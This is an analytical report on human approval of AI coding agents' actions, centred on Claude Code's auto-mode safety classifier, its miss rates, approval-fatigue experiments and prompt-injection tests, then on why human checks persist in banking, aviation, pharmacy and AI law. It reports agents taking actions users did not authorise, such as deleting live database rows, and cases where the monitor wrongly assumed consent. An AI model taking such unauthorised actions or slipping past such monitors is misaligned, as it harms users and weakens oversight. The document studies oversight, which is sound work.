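The classifier is an AI model that allows or blocks each action it checks. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without a check, since a programmer can review and undo the edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and changes outside the project.

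The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### How the default changed

At first, Claude Code required approval before every shell command and file change, and users approved 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as an experimental option on 24 March 2026, and the company made it available to all users on 10 July.

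Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the paid Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. The approval rate had reached 97% by then. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, to give administrators time to review the change.

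That exception was short-lived. In September 2026, Anthropic's documentation still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise and API sessions. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Manual remained the default for scripted sessions and for a configuration that meets American health-privacy rules. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

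An experimental option became the normal setting in less than eight months. This is much clearer evidence of delegation creep than the release of more autonomous products, because the same product now prompts its users for approval less often.

But users had been loosening the limits themselves. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions already started in the setting that never prompts for approval, and 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's terminal users had also written a rule to allow some commands without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

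In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, since it adds a check, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every command, since it removes one. The August change made auto mode the default for both groups.

Anthropic also gains when its agent stops less often. It says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may be because heavier users were more likely to adopt it.

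### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid by a research company. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

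The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow from these totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
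| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tired human's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, testers would have caught 13.6% of those, or about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too.

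Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, and it is hard to explain if they simply didn't know enough to recognise a dangerous command.

The 13.6% figure probably understates how many dangerous commands developers catch at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and someone approving commands on a live customer database has more reason to read them carefully. The announcement also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, and a checker who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic commissioned the study, published the results and benefits from them. Still, if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than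 half the classifier's rate. The classifier's advantage over people who approve commands out of habit is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The experiment did not test a careful reviewer who sees only a few important requests. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What the classifier misses

Real mistakes by agents are often less obvious than the commands in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the March version of the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, all taken from Anthropic employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

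Some of these misses resulted from reducing needless interruptions. The classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick yes-or-no filter, missed only about 7% of the 52 actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second reconsiders whatever the first flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. Users know best what they meant, so asking them should help in such cases.

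Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own settings at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model, and the rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm is overall.

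Two outside companies tested auto mode with Anthropic's cooperation. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The company made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

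That second result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no approval step. The same test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on its model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with an automated reviewer, a reduction of roughly 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

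### Independent evidence on fatigue

Research from outside Anthropic supports the idea that people stop reading prompts, though it doesn't confirm the 13.6% figure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. The reports leave out cases where the user refused in time, so they cannot show how often prompts work.

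Besides causing fatigue, many prompts give users little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt may name a script, for instance, without showing what the script does. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed one Claude Code screen so that users can no longer approve a blocked action they can't read in full.

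A high approval rate is consistent with all of these explanations. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A company that treats the 97% rate as evidence that users want agents to have more autonomy could be mistaken. Anthropic's planted commands are better evidence than the approval rate because they measure what people catch.

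People can supervise agents well in some conditions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, but they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the participants had the job of watching the agent, and prompts did not interrupt them during other work.

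Experienced users may be moving toward this kind of supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they let Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Interrupting resembles a monitoring pilot's job, because the action goes ahead unless somebody steps in. That works for an edit the user can reverse, but not for a deletion that has already finished.

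### The arithmetic of asking

If an agent, or several working at once, produced 1,000 approval prompts a day, a person spending 20 seconds on each would need 5.6 hours, most of a working day, while the agents waited. Even at the six seconds that hospital pharmacists spent on a visual check, the prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes. Reviewing five important decisions for five minutes each would take 25 minutes, and each decision would get 15 times as long as a 20-second prompt.

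Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of prompts, so few users face 1,000 today. But answering 200 prompts at 20 seconds each still takes over an hour, and each one interrupts other work.

Asking a person to approve only five of 1,000 actions helps only if those five include the dangerous ones. A person or program has to choose which actions to send for review, and a dangerous action missed at that stage never reaches the reviewer. The rule for choosing therefore matters more than the reviewer's attention, as with a bank's threshold for which payments need approval.

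A compromise would be for a person to review every action that the classifier's quick first stage flags. At the March error rates, the person would see about 85 false alarms per 1,000 harmless actions, which would take about 28 minutes to review at 20 seconds each. If the person judged every flagged action correctly, about 7% of dangerous actions would get through, compared with 17% for the full classifier. But a person who saw many harmless requests and very few dangerous ones would probably go back to approving requests without reading them.

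### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for the user to approve it before making edits. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. This suggests that they read the plans, but not necessarily that they catch more dangers in them. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, whereas a routine command leaves little to disagree with.

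Reviewing a plan can help a person catch a misunderstanding before the agent does the work. In the branch example, if the programmer saw a plan to delete branches from the shared server, she could say that she meant only her own copies. But a plan leaves out details. If it read only "delete unused branches", she might approve it without seeing that the agent's list included a branch a colleague was using. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that someone who approves a high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error", meaning a mistake in the details of a command.

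Approving the details one at a time has the opposite weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about actions that are acceptable alone but complete something forbidden. An agent might copy customer records into a report and later publish the report. Each step could look routine to a user who had forgotten the other.

People should therefore be asked for approval before substantial work begins and again before any step that nobody could undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends something close to this, with a preview of the plan before consequential work and a separate confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could reverse the action, so that deleting a temporary file doesn't look the same as deleting the only copy of something.

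The second request has to come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that asking the user after the agent has done something irreversible only notifies them and gives them no control. It also recommends judging oversight by what people detect, not by whether an approval box appears. An employer could measure this by planting harmless test requests among the real ones, as the research company did with Anthropic's testers.

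### Where other developers ask

Some developers already reserve human approval for actions with larger effects. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve or reject an action, or hand control back so that the person can change the details before the action runs.

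*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose default approval setting falls between Claude Code's Manual and auto modes. Its agents can read data and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They need a person's approval for riskier changes elsewhere and for every workflow submission, which commits the user's computing resources to a set of jobs.

Anthropic's changes in autumn 2026 did not all reduce human control. On 19 October it let add-ons to Claude Code exclude the classifier from deciding on an action, so that only the permission dialog or the program running the session can approve the action. If nobody is available to ask, Claude Code refuses it. On 4 November, however, the setup guide for agents that run on Anthropic's own service began adding a classifier to the agents' built-in tools by default, under the label "Judge risky actions".

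Two days later, Anthropic added an option that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. With this option, the limit on the agent stays in place and the agent can keep working on other things, but nobody judges whether the denied action deserved an exception.

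## What kept the checkpoints in place

The checkpoints that predate AI agents differ widely in what they cost, who insists on them, and how well they still work. The evidence for the last column is uneven, and "unknown" means that nobody has published a measurement.

| Case | Cost of a check | Gain to a rival who drops it | Who requires it | Who pays for skipping it | On paper | In practice | In effect |
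|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule for missile launches | A second officer on every alert | Slightly more readiness, smaller crews | The Air Force | The officers | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Second approval of large bank payments | Minutes of a colleague's time | Some wages | The bank or its customer | The bank, through its own losses | Yes | Yes | Partly; miss rate unknown |
| Second vote on risky loans | A back-office review | More loans, made faster | The regulator in Germany, often the bank elsewhere | The bank | Yes | For loans the bank classes as risky | Yes for mortgages, doubtful for small firms |
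| Pharmacist's product check | Six seconds in one hospital | Pharmacists' hours | State law | The pharmacist, sometimes the pharmacy | In fewer states than before | Yes, often in a hurry | Probably |
| Surgical checklist | About three minutes | Almost nothing | Health ministries and accreditors | The hospital, if anyone | Yes | About half the items at one hospital | Partly |
| Code review | Six to ten hours a week per developer | Roughly a fifth of developers' time | The company | Usually nobody | At most companies | Less at a company with an output target | Unknown |
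| Second airline pilot | A pilot's pay | The same pay | Aviation law | The airline and its pilots | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Flight engineer | A third crew member's pay | The same pay | Aviation law, then union contracts | The airline | No | No | Never established |

### Why a firm drops a check that society would keep

A firm that cares only about money keeps a check if

*c* < *p* × *L* × *s* + *F*

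Here *c* is the cost of the check per transaction, *p* is the chance that the check prevents a loss, *L* is the size of that loss, and *s* is the share of it the firm bears. The expected penalty for skipping the check, *F*, is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $2 and prevents a $50,000 loss once in 10,000 transactions. On average it saves $5 per transaction, so society gains $3 per transaction by keeping it. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, the check saves the firm just $1, less than it costs, and the firm drops it. Over a million transactions, the firm saves $2 million in checking costs and bears an extra $1 million in losses, while other people bear $4 million. A rival that still checks earns $1 less per transaction.

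An expected penalty of $2 reverses the decision, because skipping the check now costs the firm $3. If inspectors rarely notice skipped checks, the fine has to be far larger than $2. If they catch one in 1,000, the fine has to be $2,000 for the expected penalty to be $2.

But inspectors can tell whether an employee signed much more easily than whether the employee paid attention. Suppose signing without looking costs the firm 10 cents and prevents no losses. With the firm's $1 share of those losses, an empty signature costs it $1.10, compared with $2 for a real check and $3 for openly skipping the check, so the firm chooses the empty signature. A bigger fine for skipping the check would not change this, because the signature already avoids the fine. With these numbers, the firm would prefer a real check only if it bore more than 38% of the losses, or if somebody tested whether its checkers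 caught anything.

The inequality simplifies a lot. It treats the firm as a single person, although a loan officer may earn a bonus on a loan that later costs the bank money. It also assumes that the firm knows *p*, which hardly anyone in these cases did. A manager who pays for checks every month and has never seen a disaster may greatly underestimate *p*.

### What liability reaches

Liability raises *s*. It matters least for a bank's own payments and loans, because the bank loses the money whether or not anybody sues. It matters more in pharmacies, operating theatres and airliners, where the harm falls first on a patient or passenger, who may have to show that the missing check caused it.

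Proving that a missing check caused harm is fairly easy when a pharmacy has put the wrong tablets in a bottle, but much harder when a plane has crashed without a flight engineer aboard. Ten years of accident records were not enough to settle whether flight engineers made flying safer, so a passenger would have struggled to prove that the lack of one caused a particular crash. Liability can also weaken as a check becomes rarer, since a firm accused of carelessness can point out that its rivals work the same way.

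A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. If a company with $10 million in assets causes $50 million in damage, it bears at most a fifth of the loss, even if a court holds it liable for everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls such a firm "judgment-proof" and cites strong evidence of the problem from environmental accidents. For a large bank or pharmacy chain, this limit matters only in a catastrophe.

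Customers can sometimes punish a careless firm by buying elsewhere instead of going to court. Trout finds that this works less well when customers can't judge safety. A patient doesn't know how long the pharmacist looked at the bottle, and an online shopper doesn't know whether anyone read the shop's code.

### How a common rule removes a rival's advantage

A legal duty penalizes firms that skip the check and also changes how they compete. In the invented example, if every firm has to spend $2 on the check, each can raise its price by about $2 without losing customers to a rival that skips it. If a firm would keep the check as long as its rivals did, it no longer risks being the only one that keeps it.

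The second pilot is the clearest case. An airline could cut its fares by flying with only one pilot, but the law forbids this for every airline. The German loan rule gives weaker protection, because a bank can gain an advantage by defining risky loans more narrowly than its rivals do.

Even when firms can't gain by skipping a check, they may benefit from persuading the regulator to drop it or from resisting new rules that would make it work better. In Nevada, the pharmacy chains' trade association paid for the analysis that preceded the withdrawal of minimum staffing levels. Regulators also change their minds for good reasons, as some states did when trials of technician checking went well. Regulation protected the flight engineer and the pharmacist's product check from competition until regulators accepted a substitute.

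Licensing puts part of the penalty for skipping a check on an individual. A pharmacist who skips one saves her employer a few seconds but risks her own livelihood, so she has a reason to resist pressure from a manager. But being licensed does not ensure she has enough time to do each check well. Approvers at banks and reviewers at software companies usually have no licence to lose, which makes it easier for them to approve something they have barely read.

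### When norms hold without law

Most Swiss hospitals adopted the surgical time-out, and software companies adopted code review, without being legally required to. The time-out is quick, and everyone in the room would notice if the surgeon refused to hold it. Code review takes a lot of work, but developers also learn from it.

Both norms have been better at making sure the check happens than at making sure people pay attention during it. Surgical teams in Copenhagen always held the time-out but spoke fewer than half its items aloud. Colleagues can see whether a pause or an approval happened more easily than they can see how carefully someone looked.

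Norms also depend on people having enough time to follow them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined when the output of code changes tripled, probably because reviewers ran out of time rather than because the norm had weakened.

### What insurers ask of banks

American banks commonly buy a "bond", an insurance policy against theft by employees and certain other frauds. Beazley's *Application for a Financial Institution Bond, Standard Form No. 24* (1993) requires a bank to state whether it divides duties so that nobody controls a transaction from beginning to end. The bank must also state whether all its staff take at least two consecutive weeks of holiday each year, which gives colleagues a chance to find anything an absent employee has hidden. Barings did not divide duties in its Singapore office.

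The bank completes the form for every new bond and again each year. It must explain any "no" answer, and the insurer can cancel the bond if the bank gives a false answer on something important. Some insurers ask about human approval more directly. The Hartford's *Deception Fraud (Social Engineering) Supplemental Application for Financial Institutions Bonds* (2021) requires a bank to say whether two people approve transfers that are large, go to a new account or leave the country. The law firm Miller Nash warns banks that their bonds often require stricter verification, such as dual control, than their own procedures do.

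Insurers and regulators reinforce each other's demands for internal controls. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, may require a bank to have a bond. The FDIC's *Fidelity and Other Indemnity Protection* says an insurer may make the bank meet certain conditions first, and may offer narrower cover if the bank's internal controls are poor. The FDIC also has its own reasons for wanting banks to split transactions between people. Its *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) explains that one person's work then verifies another's, and that fraud becomes much less likely.

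Requiring two people to approve a payment does not ensure that two people take part, as a case at a Minnesota bank with five employees shows. FindLaw's *State Bank of Bellingham v. BancInsure, Inc* describes a Federal Reserve payment system that required two employees to insert separate physical tokens and enter separate passwords. In October 2011, one employee made a transfer using her own token and password and a colleague's, then left both tokens in the running computer overnight. A thief who had infected the computer with malware sent two payments to Poland. An intermediary bank reversed one, but the Minnesota bank lost $485,000.

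The insurer refused to pay, arguing among other things that the bond excluded losses caused by employees. The courts ordered it to pay about $620,000, including interest. In 2016 an appeals court agreed that the theft was the overriding cause of the loss, even if the employees' carelessness had played an essential part. The bank recovered its money even though it had let one person carry out a control designed for two. Insurers can write policies that exclude such losses more explicitly.

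### Cyber and malpractice insurers

By 2022, most cyber insurers required multi-factor login, according to Insurance Journal (2022). This means a user needs a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It is not a human checkpoint, because no second person takes part, but it shows how quickly insurers can spread a precaution when they agree on it.

One company lost its cover over the requirement. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor login, and its policy began in April 2022. After a ransomware attack on the company in May, Travelers concluded that the statement was false. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers told a court that it would not have sold the policy if it had known.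 In August the two sides agreed to have the court cancel the policy from its first day, which left the company without cover for the attack.

Travelers challenged what its customer had written on the application, while the Minnesota bank's insurer relied on exclusions in the policy. Both insurers investigated only after a loss. That saves insurers the expense of inspecting every customer, but a firm that neglects a control and has no accident may never hear about it from its insurer.

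There is much less evidence that malpractice insurers have kept human checks in place. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* examines insurers' influence in five areas of liability, including medical malpractice. It lists seven methods of influence, including risk-based pricing, loss-prevention advice and research. An insurer could use any of these to encourage a second check, but the visible pressure behind the pharmacist's product check and the surgical checklist came from licensing boards, health ministries and accreditors.

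### Do insurers act as regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers could regulate safety better than governments in some areas. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they reason that insurers have better information and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Car insurers, for example, fund crash tests, have lobbied for airbags and often give a 20% discount to drivers who install an anti-theft tracking device. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite some evidence that workplaces become safer when insurers adjust an employer's premium to its accident record.

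The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites their work for cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate or encouraged policyholders to treat safety as box-ticking. Insurers also compete with each other, so one that insists on an expensive check may lose business to one that doesn't.

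Part of the disagreement is about what to compare insurance with. An insured firm has less reason to be careful because somebody else will pay for its losses, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer that demands dual control may only be restoring the care that an uninsured bank would have taken anyway. Trout therefore credits insurance with a net regulatory effect only if insurers' efforts more than make up for the moral hazard. Bank bonds largely cover the bank's own losses, which it would have wanted to prevent even without insurance. The application forms are therefore good evidence that insurers want two people involved, but weak evidence that insurance makes banks more careful overall.

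An insurer also has no reason to prevent losses it will not have to pay for. In the invented example, the firm's share of the expected loss was $1 per transaction. An insurer that takes over this $1 would not fund a $2 check either, because the other $4 falls on people whom neither has to compensate. Insurance could still save the check if the firm had underestimated the danger. It could also help if the firm was liable for the full $5 but too poor to pay, since an insurer with enough money would then charge for the whole risk. Trout points out that such a firm would not buy the cover voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

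Insurers also often let customers choose their precautions, which is another weakness if the goal is to preserve a human check. Ben-Shahar and Logue consider this an advantage over uniform regulation, because each firm can take the precautions that suit it and pay a premium that reflects them. But a firm could decide that a higher premium is cheaper than paying a second person, and its rivals might then do the same.

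Trout expects insurance to be most effective against rare catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers. Few of the checkpoints in the table guard against such catastrophes. The two-person rule does, but the government bears that risk itself. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well insurance can work where Trout expects it to work best.

### Cheapness, self-interest and habit

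Some checks may have lasted because they added little burden. That is probably the best explanation for the surgical checklist, and it helps explain why the Air Force accepted a second officer sooner than it accepted coded locks. It cannot explain the second pilot, whom airlines pay on every flight, and it doesn't fit code review well.

Professional self-interest plausibly helped preserve the checks done by pilots and pharmacists, who keep jobs or status when the law reserves a task for them. Pilots' unions kept a third person in some Boeing 737s for more than a decade after the government had certified the aircraft for two, but they eventually lost. Pharmacists' own associations helped run the trials that moved the product check to technicians, which suggests that a profession may give up a check when it sees better uses for its members' time.

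On the children's ward described earlier, the second signature for oral medicines seems to have survived through habit or a wish for control. Habit can preserve a check as long as nobody has a strong reason to reconsider it, but it is a weaker explanation for checks that people have openly challenged. For example, manufacturers asked European regulators to consider allowing flights with fewer pilots, and the regulators kept the two-pilot rule after studying the evidence.

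In other cases the check has survived mostly in name. The Minnesota bank still had two tokens and two passwords, but one employee was using both sets. Keeping such a check is so little burden that even a small risk of a penalty is reason enough to do it. Its survival is therefore not evidence that liability, regulation or anything else has overcome competitive pressure.

The second pilot is the strongest example of a check that survived competitive pressure. The check is expensive, two people carry it out on almost every flight, and simulator studies provide some evidence that it works. Pilots' unions defend it, but the same unions could not save the flight engineer's job. The most important difference may be that aviation law still requires at least two pilots, whereas the flight engineer lost that kind of protection in 1965.

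## Whether the same forces can hold for AI agents

The law that protects the second airline pilot specifies how many people are required and applies to every airline. Hardly any law does the same for AI. The closest equivalent is one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only one use.

### Europe's two-person check

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Suppose a football club uses it to spot banned fans at its stadium. The European Commission's *Article 14* bars the club from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. "Separately" implies the independence that nurses' checks on the children's ward almost never had.

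The two-person check doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This large exception covers some of the uses where an error would do the most harm. A wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest, which is more serious than a fan losing an afternoon to a wrong match at the stadium.

Article 14 is looser for other high-risk systems. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. Nobody has to approve an action before it happens, so the overseer is closer to a monitoring pilot than to a bank's checker. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that sorts job applications counts, but one that writes code for an online shop probably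 doesn't.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to technical standards and Commission guidelines that are still unfinished. That is plausible, though the same reason could also be used to justify another delay.

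The missing standards matter because there is no agreed way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well the oversight works. The surgical teams in Copenhagen show what a checklist could miss. Companies will probably still prefer checklists because they take far less work.

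### A person has to confirm a dismissal

California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower and has a clearer checkpoint. It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. According to the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. If that person finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

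Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for packing too slowly, when in fact her scanner kept failing. The act lets the reviewer use either the data behind the recommendation or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Both reviews appear to comply, although a reviewer who opens the scan records will find the same slow times, while one who talks to the supervisor may hear about the scanner.

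The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the act does not define "primarily relies". Some employers will therefore claim that a manager also weighed other things. But once a civil case has established that a system made the decision, the employer bears the burden of proving either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human review. That burden could matter a good deal, as it did in the disputes over airline crews.

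The penalty is small, at $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $60, the penalty alone justifies it only if more than 12% of violations are discovered. Earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages under the act, but legislators removed that right, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A dismissed worker may still have a claim under other employment law.

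Competitive pressure shaped the act before anyone had to comply with it. In 2025 the governor vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Business groups had objected to the cost for small firms that use contractors, and the state's Chamber of Commerce campaigned against AI rules that it said could hurt California's competitiveness (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*). The enacted version doesn't cover the rejection of job applicants, where software makes the most decisions and human review would take the most hours.

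### Prescription renewals in Utah

A state can relax a licensing rule that has required human sign-off for a century, as Utah did with prescriptions. Only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's officials can waive state laws for AI companies whose technology looks promising. They did so for Doctronic, whose chatbot began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

A patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure visits the company's website and confirms her identity. The chatbot asks about her medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the chatbot can renew 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions. The chatbot may not renew controlled drugs, prescribe anything new or change a treatment.

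The patient pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A human check is hard to sustain at that price, because if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, even a two-minute check costs $5.

Doctors check every renewal at first. Dinsmore, a law firm, says that once they have checked 250 in a class of drugs, the system can renew drugs in that class on its own, and reviewers then sample about 10% of its prescriptions. (*Utah's Experiment* describes the threshold as the first 250 patients.) Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If the rate were one in 1,000, a 10% sample would pick up about one of the ten serious errors in every 10,000 renewals, and a review after the fact wouldn't stop it. The pharmacist's clinical review would then be the last human check before the patient took the drug.

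The early results are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When the system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

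Utah's stages resemble the pharmacy trials, in which technicians took over the product check only after someone had measured their accuracy. But pharmacists' associations helped run those trials, while Utah's doctors had no such role. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. In March, eleven board members asked the state to halt it. The programme's own board consists of five AI specialists, none of them doctors.

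Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October three more companies had joined the experiment and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### A gap in the guidance for banks

In April 2026 the main US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these kinds of AI.

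The exclusion has limited effect, because the guidance covers how banks build, test and govern their models, not who approves a payment, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. Other rules, such as those on internal controls, still apply. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a sentence from the guidance under which a bank's own risk management should guide its controls on anything out of scope. A bank and its rivals can therefore each decide how closely people check their agents.

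### What the courts have decided

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel to a family funeral. It told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

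The ruling makes an airline pay for its chatbot's mistakes, but it gives the airline little reason to have a person read each answer. Suppose one answer in 50,000 leads to an award of $800. The expected loss is 1.6 cents per answer, enough to pay an employee earning $20 an hour for about three seconds. The airline can reduce mistakes much more cheaply by improving the chatbot.

*Mobley v. Workday* could involve far larger sums. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether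 the software discriminated.

A human check might help a defendant like Workday a little. The court distinguished software that takes part in a hiring decision from software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria, so a supplier is probably safer if people make the decision. But software can take part in the decision just by recommending some candidates over others. A manager's approval of each rejection also would not excuse an employer whose process unlawfully screened out older people.

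Both cases push losses back onto companies, so a company bears more of the potential loss when it decides whether to keep human sign-off. But the amount it owes doesn't depend on whether a person checked the output. A company can add a human checker, test the software better or accept occasional damages awards, and it will choose whichever costs least.

### The moral crumple zone

Liability can also keep a person in place for a bad reason. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. But while a crumple zone protects the driver, blaming this person protects the system and the company behind it, even though the person had little control over what happened.

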